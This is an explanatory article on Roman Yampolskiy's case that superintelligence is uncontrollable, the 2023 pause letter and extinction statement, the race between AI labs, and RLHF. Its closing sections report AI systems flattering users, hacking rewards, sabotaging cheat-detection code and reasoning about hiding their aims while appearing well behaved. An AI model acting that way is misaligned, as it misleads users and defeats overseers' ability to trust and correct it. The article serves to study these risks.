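# Roman Yampolskiy's support for pausing AI and open letters on AI risk

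## Yampolskiy's work on AI control before 2023

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, argues that nobody should build an AI much smarter than people because nobody knows how to control one. For more than a decade, he made versions of this case mainly in academic papers. It became a public position in March 2023, when he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to temporarily stop training their most powerful systems. He has since gone further and opposes building an AI much smarter than people until someone proves that people can control it.

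Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as designing drugs or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all. Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, while alignment means making the system pursue what people intend. A benevolent machine that nobody could switch off would be aligned but not under control. Control is also possible without alignment, if operators can reliably shut down a machine with bad goals.

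Yampolskiy came to AI control from computer security. After finishing a doctoral thesis on intrusion detection in 2008, Yampolskiy went on to run a cybersecurity laboratory at Louisville. Security researchers assume an opponent who is looking for the one hole in a defence, and Yampolskiy's later work on AI rests on much the same assumption. In a biography for the Future of Life Institute, Yampolskiy lists a 2010 fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of concern about superintelligence. The biography also names the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, among the funders of Yampolskiy's research.

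### Early calls to restrict AGI research

The University of Louisville, in a *Q&A* (2024), credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. In that year's conference paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy argued that researchers were wrong to want machines that make ethical decisions or have rights, and should instead found a new branch of engineering. Yampolskiy challenged them to build systems that can prove they are safe, even while repeatedly redesigning themselves. This early demand for proof was a research problem that Yampolskiy hoped somebody would solve.

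The longer version of the paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), explicitly calls for restrictions. Yampolskiy and Fox did not object to narrow AI for jobs like sorting mail or checking spelling, but they called AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" unethical. They proposed that boards of AI experts, modelled on those that vet medical research, review each proposal and decide whether it might lead to AGI. If it might, the response could range from supervision or funding limits to "a partial or complete ban". As precedents they cited university review boards and the safety rules that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s. Those arrangements applied mostly to academic scientists, and a review board has much less power over a company that pays for its own research.

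In a blunter 2013 blog post, *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy left out the qualification about safety design and wrote that AGI research as such "should be considered unethical", with a possible exception for work on safety and control. The main reason was that machines able to solve any problem and improve themselves could outcompete people in every field, to the point of extinction. Yampolskiy added that an AGI might be able to suffer, which would also make experimenting on it wrong.

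In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), Yampolskiy reviewed proposals to outlaw faster processors and to give up research on superintelligence. He remarked that enforcing them would not be trivial unless society as a whole took up an "Amish-like" life without technology. Answering readers' questions about the safety-engineering work, he called delay desirable but doubted that anyone could carry it out.

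Yampolskiy also worked in these years on ways to confine AI, such as sealing it off and asking it only questions whose answers a person could check, but Yampolskiy and Fox already regarded confinement as a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence. In a survey that Yampolskiy (2015) posted online, he and the researcher Kaj Sotala named regulation and confinement among the most promising measures for the medium term, and value learning, in which an AI system works out what people value, among the most promising for the long term.

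### The argument of *On Controllability of AI*

Five years later, Yampolskiy had lost most of that optimism. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he begins by objecting that researchers on AI control had not checked whether the problem is solvable, as computer scientists normally do before putting resources into a problem. He could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that a solution exists. A solution would have to let people stay safely in control and still benefit from a superior intelligence. Yampolskiy does not accept partial safety as safety when the possible harm is extinction.

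The paper deals with the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy grants that anyone can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely. A method for controlling the superintelligence would presumably work in easier cases too. But if no such method exists, that does not show whether people could control an AI that is only somewhat smarter than they are, or one that cannot rewrite itself. Yampolskiy leaves those cases for later work.

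To illustrate what "control" might mean, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they probably want a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at the gym because it has calculated that a workout would do the passenger good. With each version, the car acts more sensibly but the passenger has less control over it.

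Explicit control is unsafe, as the highway example shows. Yampolskiy also offers a proof that it is impossible, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). An AI given the order "Disobey!" fails to follow it whether it obeys or disobeys, because obeying the order means disobeying it. The logic is sound but settles very little, because it only rules out a machine that obeys every conceivable order, including contradictory ones, and no safety plan needs such a machine. A car that responded to "Disobey!" with an error message would still stop when the passenger told it to.

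Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticising a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H₀ and the idealised version H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. The AI would serve H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, whose values the people of H₀ might find unacceptable, so it would have to override living people or remake them. The idealised humanity might even conclude that nobody should have children. Delegated control is, almost by definition, not control. Whether it is also unsafe depends on how far the idealised values would drift from ours, and Yampolskiy calls a bad outcome likely without deriving that conclusion.

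Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He treats them as mixtures of the two extremes, each giving up some safety for some control or the reverse: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He compares people in the protected position to babies, whose parents look after them well but who are not in charge. But he also allows that people could find a balance, sacrificing some capability to keep some control, and that the resulting system could be very useful while posing only limited risk. This is quite a large concession, because it limits the argument to complete control over an AI of unlimited capability and doesn't rule out partial control over a less capable one.

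### Impossibility results and what they prove

The rest of Yampolskiy's case relies on impossibility results, which are proofs or arguments that some task cannot be done. He collects them from thirteen fields, including control theory, economics and astronomy, and also wrote a survey of such results with Mario Brcic. The most relevant come from computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as being safe.

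A proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which Yampolskiy quotes, applies the same idea to harm. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first and, if the first finishes, does something harmful. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore reveal whether the first program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

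Yampolskiy's own contribution is an argument that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could would be as intelligent as the machine, which the definition of superintelligence excludes. The argument covers only exact actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that rough statistical forecasts remain possible. People can also often know that a system will respect some limit without knowing what it will do. For example, programmers can make sure that a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can predict which moves it will make.

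The main objection to both the argument from Rice's theorem and the harm proof is that even if no method works for every possible system, one carefully designed system may still be controllable. Engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose to build one whose safety they can check. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that fortunately they do not face that task.

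Yampolskiy concedes that this is right in theory but responds by estimating who will build AGI first. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drew some 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there drew perhaps 100, from which he infers that about 1% of researchers cared about safety. If they were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would do about 9% of the work, leaving a 91% chance that the first AGI comes from people who did not design it to be safe. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, and in any case this is now a forecast about people's priorities, which can change, rather than an impossibility argument.

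Yampolskiy has a better answer to Russell, but gives it only one sentence. Companies train their most capable AI systems as neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so nobody chooses their inner workings. In the paper's conclusion, Yampolskiy states that people do not control such a system "by definition". The definition alone proves nothing, but the worry behind it is serious because Russell's reply assumes that designers choose how the system works.

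### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy's remaining reply is that his critics misplace the burden of proof. He thinks it falls on those who claim that the problem is solvable, in practice those who want to build the machine, and that nobody has to prove control impossible. Ideally, he would have them produce a working method rather than a theoretical argument that one exists.

There are good reasons to use this as a rule for deciding what to do. Regulators require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible. If the stakes are as Yampolskiy describes, the lack of proof that control is impossible is a bad reason to go ahead.

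But the rule only determines who should wait while the question is open. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's point that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who adds that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how hard it is. In the paper's abstract and in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy claims only that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. In the 2020 conclusion, he goes much further and asserts that no possible design for a superintelligence is safe. That claim also carries a burden of proof, which the theorems don't meet.

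Yampolskiy also argues in the same paper that even if somebody did build a safe superintelligence, proving it safe would be impossible. If so, builders who had to prove safety before proceeding could never proceed.

### Why the safety would have to last

Yampolskiy considers partial success at controlling AI insufficient because control has to hold for as long as the machine exists. There seems to be no evidence, Yampolskiy writes, that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) writes that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds. Yampolskiy thinks that standard is unachievable because every security system eventually fails. Even for everyday software, Yampolskiy (2021) points out, users typically have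 to accept a licence in which the developer disclaims all responsibility for whether the product works.

A small yearly risk can become large over a long period. Suppose a superintelligence brings a 1% chance of disaster each year, independently of other years. The chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster is about 63%. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The result also depends on the yearly risk never falling. If that risk halved every ten years, perhaps because engineers learned from near misses, the chance of disaster within the century would be about 18% and would hardly rise after that.

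It therefore matters a lot whether the yearly risk rises or falls. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, with failures becoming more frequent and more serious as AI grows more capable. The maxim that every security system eventually fails doesn't show which will happen, because it gives no failure rate and would be true even of a system that failed once in a million years.

### What Yampolskiy recommended in 2020

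Given these arguments, Yampolskiy's recommendations are surprisingly mild. He wants more funding for safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts even if they never make it completely safe. This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to count partial safety, but he has kept to it. When the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that imperfect solutions only serve to justify reckless development, Yampolskiy replied that such work might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which could still be better than nothing.

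In the paper, Yampolskiy also suggests looking into collections of powerful narrow systems as a substitute for a single general one, and asks that any path people choose be reversible. He says little about stopping the technology, beyond writing that "limited moratoriums" (temporary pauses imposed by governments) and "even partial bans" on certain types of AI deserve consideration. The 2013 proposal had included complete bans on research that might lead to uncontrolled AGI. Seven years later, Yampolskiy was far more certain that AI could not be controlled, but he proposed milder restrictions.

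## The two open letters of 2023

In 2020 Yampolskiy wrote only that limited moratoriums deserved consideration. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause. Two months later he signed a statement on extinction risk, as did the heads of three leading AI companies.

### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. The institute, an AI think tank, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules for advanced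 AI, with outside experts auditing whether companies followed them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Most AI work could continue under the proposed pause. Only a handful of companies were able to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, and they could keep selling their existing products. The institute wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. It also asked governments for a long list of measures that they could have adopted without a pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

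A footnote on the Future of Life Institute's web version of the pause letter lists human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics as precedents. These examples suggest that societies can refrain from doing what is technically possible. They are odd precedents for a six-month pause, though, because bans on human cloning are not temporary. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) offers a closer parallel, which Yampolskiy and Fox had also used. Biologists halted their experiments with recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference set safety rules. They could resume because they found rules that worked, but Yampolskiy doubts that such rules exist for superintelligence.

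In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the letter's wording left unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Regulators could in principle measure that, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a fixed limit would allow more powerful systems over time. This would hardly matter during a six-month pause but would matter a lot during a long ban.

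The choice of six months puzzled some readers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he recalls a colleague who had signed telling him that academics had started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety, and that OpenAI made the work obsolete by releasing GPT-4 a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but would be enough to get papers into conferences. The World Economic Forum quotes Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted on the draft, as saying that governments move slowly and a pause would let regulation catch up. The institute admitted that the reforms it listed would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

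### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no request for a pause or any other specific policy. The Center kept it short to help experts speak openly about the most severe risks and see how many others shared their concern.

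Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

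The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) pointed out that no executives from the major AI companies had supported the March letter. Some of their employees had, including three research scientists at DeepMind who appear on the institute's list of prominent signatories. The list also includes Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller company Stability AI.

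### Yampolskiy's signatures

The March letter's web page shows a total of 31,810 signatures but no names. A PDF that the institute made on 5 May 2023, when the letter had 27,565 signatures, lists a sample of the most prominent signatories. The list includes "Roman Yampolskiy, Professor", with no university given.

The date of the PDF matters because the early list was unreliable. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added false names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among them. By 31 March the institute had improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, and the PDF dates from five weeks later.

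Yampolskiy's second signature is easier to document. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It lists him as an associate professor of computer science at the University of Louisville, directly after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Neither list gives anyone's reasons for signing. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute collected comments from eight prominent signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, but Yampolskiy was not one of them. How the two letters relate to his views must therefore be inferred from his other work.

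### How the two texts fit Yampolskiy's argument

If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, no amount of research will change that. Yampolskiy's reasoning therefore implies an indefinite stop, at least for superintelligence, which is much more than the six-month pause proposed in the letter.

In another respect, the letter asks for more than the impossibility argument supports. The pause would have stopped companies from training anything even slightly more powerful than GPT-4, and the argument does not cover such systems. Yampolskiy more or less said so a year later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He compares lasting control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, but allows that developers may do a good job with GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7. He expects the trouble to come later, as systems keep improving and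 eventually modify themselves.

Somebody who holds this view needs a further reason to stop at GPT-4. Yudkowsky gave one in a TIME article of 29 March 2023, arguing that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie and that a lab might cross one without noticing. That is a good reason for leaving a wide margin, but it doesn't show that the margin should begin at GPT-4 or that it would be safe to resume after six months.

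The letter comes much closer to Yampolskiy's position when it says that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems that could have larger effects. Like Yampolskiy, it places the burden of proof on the builders. He also thinks it is impossible to prove a superintelligence safe, so the standard would amount to a permanent ban if he applied it. Russell could sign the same words hoping that developers would one day meet the standard, because he thinks people may be able to design machines they can control. The institute evidently shared that hope, and ended the letter by looking forward to a "long AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has.

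Signing was still reasonable for someone with Yampolskiy's views. A six-month pause is the kind of limited moratorium he had said deserved consideration, and a person who wants a permanent stop can support a temporary one as a first step. Even Yudkowsky, who refused to sign, called the proposal "an improvement on the margin".

The May statement is less informative about what its signatories wanted. Altman could sign it and go on training larger models, and Yudkowsky could sign it two months after calling for an end to all large training runs. Yampolskiy's signature shows that he considered extinction from AI a leading global problem, which was already clear from his papers. Given his view of partial safety, he might well have preferred a stronger verb than "mitigating". Governments try to reduce the risk of nuclear war while keeping their nuclear weapons, and an AI company could likewise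 try to reduce the risk from superintelligence while still building it.

### Present harms and distant ones

Some of the sharpest criticism of the March letter came from researchers it cites. Its first footnote refers to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, replied through Gebru's institute, DAIR, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" deploying it, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

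The four authors pointed to companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed those proposals. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they linked the institute to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, and said they were "dismayed" at the number of computing professionals involved. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

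The institute replied that it took present harms such as discrimination and misinformation seriously, had supported laws against them, and saw no conflict between the two concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* made a similar case for the May statement. It argued that the same remedies often help with both kinds of risk, and gave the example of legal liability for developers, which would cover copyright infringement and also help with chemical weapons.

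This answer is fair for the wider list of reforms but works less well for the pause, which would have left every existing product on the market and done nothing for people already harmed by biased systems. The critics were right that the headline demand addressed future systems. Whether that was a mistake depends on how dangerous those systems would be, and people can care about wrongful arrests and still think superintelligence uncontrollable. The critics also dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, which was partly a judgement about the models of early 2023 and became harder to defend as models improved. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, criticised it in March, arguing that AI can worsen existential risks without reaching human-level intelligence, and signed the statement on extinction two months later.

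### Yudkowsky's case for a longer stop

Yudkowsky complained that the letter asked for too little. In the TIME article, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed at the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

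He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computation used for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He argued that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky was less pessimistic than Yampolskiy about whether the problem can be solved. He wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new scientific insight. Yampolskiy, who thought control was impossible, signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky rejected as far too short.

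The best defence of the letter against Yudkowsky is that a short pause is politically easier, since it needs only a few companies to agree, whereas a permanent worldwide ban needs states that are prepared to use force. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his plan. But the letter's more modest proposal was not adopted either, and some of its backers had never expected it to be. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not thought the letter would stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, also doubted that anyone would agree to a pause.

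### Suspicions of company publicity

Critics of the May statement asked why people who warned of extinction were building the technology. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that apocalyptic talk about AI's power served as marketing for someone in Altman's position. After the statement's release, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated about a link to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules legislators wrote. An opinion article in Scientific American set the statement against the industry's "end-of-days hype" and named wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threats.

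This suspicion has some basis. The executives signed the statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the March letter, which would have interrupted their business. The March letter raised a similar suspicion because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute and Musk was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT soon after he signed.

Commercial motives explain much less about the academics. Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and Yampolskiy had called for restrictions on AGI research about a decade before the chatbot boom. Safety researchers do gain funding and attention when people take the risk seriously, so they are not entirely disinterested. But a signatory's motives are poor evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

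### What followed

No general pause took place. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but outsiders could not verify this and it did not bind any other company. Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that by September companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI companies acknowledged the possible need for a pause but could not or would not say when or how it might happen.

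Politicians did respond. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the May statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, but the Biden administration now had a research plan that called for work on existential risk from AGI. The institute also pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It is hard to tell how much of this the two letters caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were attracting politicians' attention anyway.

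Six months later, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the March letter, saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and no major company had committed to revealing what data it used to train its models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

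## Criticism of the race between AI companies and of training by human feedback

The companies did not pause in 2023 because, according to Yampolskiy, stopping alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage. He accuses the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, of competing to build superintelligence without any method of control that would still work once they succeeded. In June 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI might be two years away and that nobody had a working safety mechanism "or even a prototype for one".

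He made the charge at more length in an April 2026 interview with Triggernometry, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. The heads of the labs, he said, "cannot say no to investors, because they'll be replaced" by somebody who says yes. Investors have paid so much for their shares that normal profits would disappoint them. Yampolskiy thinks the prices make sense only if the companies can deliver free labour, which he valued at roughly $10 trillion a year. He also said that if a government halted research, the leading company would keep its lead. That is awkward for a supporter of a pause, because companies that expect one have a reason to speed up before it comes.

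In an undated statement for the campaign group ControlAI, Yampolskiy also blames "unrestrained ambition", but he mostly treats the race as a problem of incentives. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he said the companies reason that if one of them stops, the others will replace it and carry on, so stopping achieves nothing. He said this "makes sense theoretically".

### The race as a two-company game

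A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the reasoning. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one point more by racing. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose that racing, by one company or both, brings a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves everyone with −10. A lone racer can expect 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. This falls below 3, the payoff when both hold back, if *p* is more than 1/14, about 7%. Above that level, a company that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

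If the rival is already racing, though, joining in yields 2 − 12*p* and holding back yields 1 − 11*p*. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

| Expected payoff | No risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone racer | 4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Rival of a lone racer | 1 | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| Both race (each) | 2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

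At a 20% risk, two companies that both understand the danger can still end up racing, even though each expects to lose by it. With these payoffs, a company should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will do the same. At a 10% risk, it needs to be about 69% sure. Belief in the danger makes restraint easier, but may not stop a race between companies that distrust each other.

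The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created a 20% risk, a company facing a racing rival would expect −0.1 from holding back and −0.4 from racing, so it should hold back even if its rival doesn't. The excuse that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore weaker if competition makes companies careless.

Yampolskiy puts the chance that superintelligence ends in human extinction above 99%. At 99%, a company gains only 0.01 points by joining the race, so executives who agreed with him would have almost no selfish reason to join. Presumably most think the risk is much lower, or that it would be lower if their own company won. Yampolskiy sees something similar in Elon Musk, who warned about AI and funded safety research. By Yampolskiy's account, Musk realised he was failing to stop the technology and decided the successful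 project might as well be his own.

### What staff at the labs said in 2026

People at AI companies now describe the race in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to help develop the means of slowing everyone together. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

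This is good evidence that the competitive pressure is real, since the signatories work under it and many presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, but it is weaker evidence that the companies have no choice. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to. He said the heads of the labs did not want to hear this and would only consider steps that others took too.

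Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, complaining that the company was racing to superintelligence because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). A company that thinks this way will race harder the more dangerous it considers the technology, because it fears what a less careful rival would do. Warnings like Yampolskiy's could then make the race worse, unless they also convince the company that it could not control a superintelligence either. Yampolskiy makes that argument when he says that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, because the outcome is the same if nobody can control it.

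### How RLHF works

The labs' best-known way of making their models behave better is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF starts with a model that has learned to predict text. This model can continue almost any passage, but it is as likely to imitate a rude forum post as to answer a question helpfully.

The company has the model write two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. Ordinary users can supply similar information. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* gives the example of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which provide OpenAI with training data.

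The company then uses the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, for example, A's score ends up about 0.4 higher. The scores don't record who the other 40% were or why they disagreed.

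Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model might produce strange answers that score well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, credits RLHF with making language models helpful and mostly harmless. But the training rewards what people approve of, which may not be what they need. A rater can easily tell whether a reply is polite but may miss a flaw in a long computer program, so a model can score higher by hiding the flaw than by disclosing it. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that the usual goals of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness conflict,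 so raters have to trade them off.

RLHF also works only on behaviour that is visible to a person or the reward model. Two models could give identical answers throughout training, one because it is honest and the other because honest answers earn a high score. They would get the same reward but might behave quite differently in a situation that training never covered.

### What Yampolskiy says about RLHF

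Yampolskiy seems to have said little about RLHF by name, and people who cite him as a critic of it are mostly extending his general remarks on safety training. In the Triggernometry interview, he complained that safety research had stopped at "filters and bans", meaning lists of forbidden words and topics, which he said do nothing to the model itself. That fairly describes a program that screens a model's answers, but RLHF changes the model. Later in the interview, he described "after-the-fact filtering" as the stage at which a company instils its values, which sounds more like RLHF, so he may be conflating the two.

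Yampolskiy came closest to the standard objection in his 2024 conversation with Fridman, when he said that a system would lie if it worked out that a person would be very happy to hear something and that saying it would bring "more points". The system needs no long-term plan to do this, because the pleasing lie is the best answer each time. In April 2026 he made the related point that developers modify or replace models that fail their tests, so the models that remain are those that pass, whether or not they can be trusted outside the test.

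### Flattery and reward hacking

OpenAI soon provided an example of the first problem. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

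OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The episode supports the objection that RLHF can teach a model to please people at their expense. OpenAI noticed the failure and reversed it within days, which was possible because the flattery was so obvious. A model that gave subtly bad advice might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

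A study at Anthropic tested whether RLHF could repair a model that had already learned bad behaviour. Companies now train models on many tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes get the reward without doing the task, for example by making the program exit early with a success signal. Researchers call this reward hacking.

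In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear well behaved while hiding its real aims.

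The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat-style requests. The model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. A company that tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem solved. This is probably the best experimental support for the claim that RLHF does not guarantee good behavior in new situations.

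In the same paper, however, RLHF safety training also worked on agent tasks when the researchers used a more varied set of situations. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being bad. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against narrow safety training than against RLHF in general. The researchers also deliberately created the conditions for cheating, so their percentages do not describe the models that Anthropic sells.

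### Automated safety research and layers of defence

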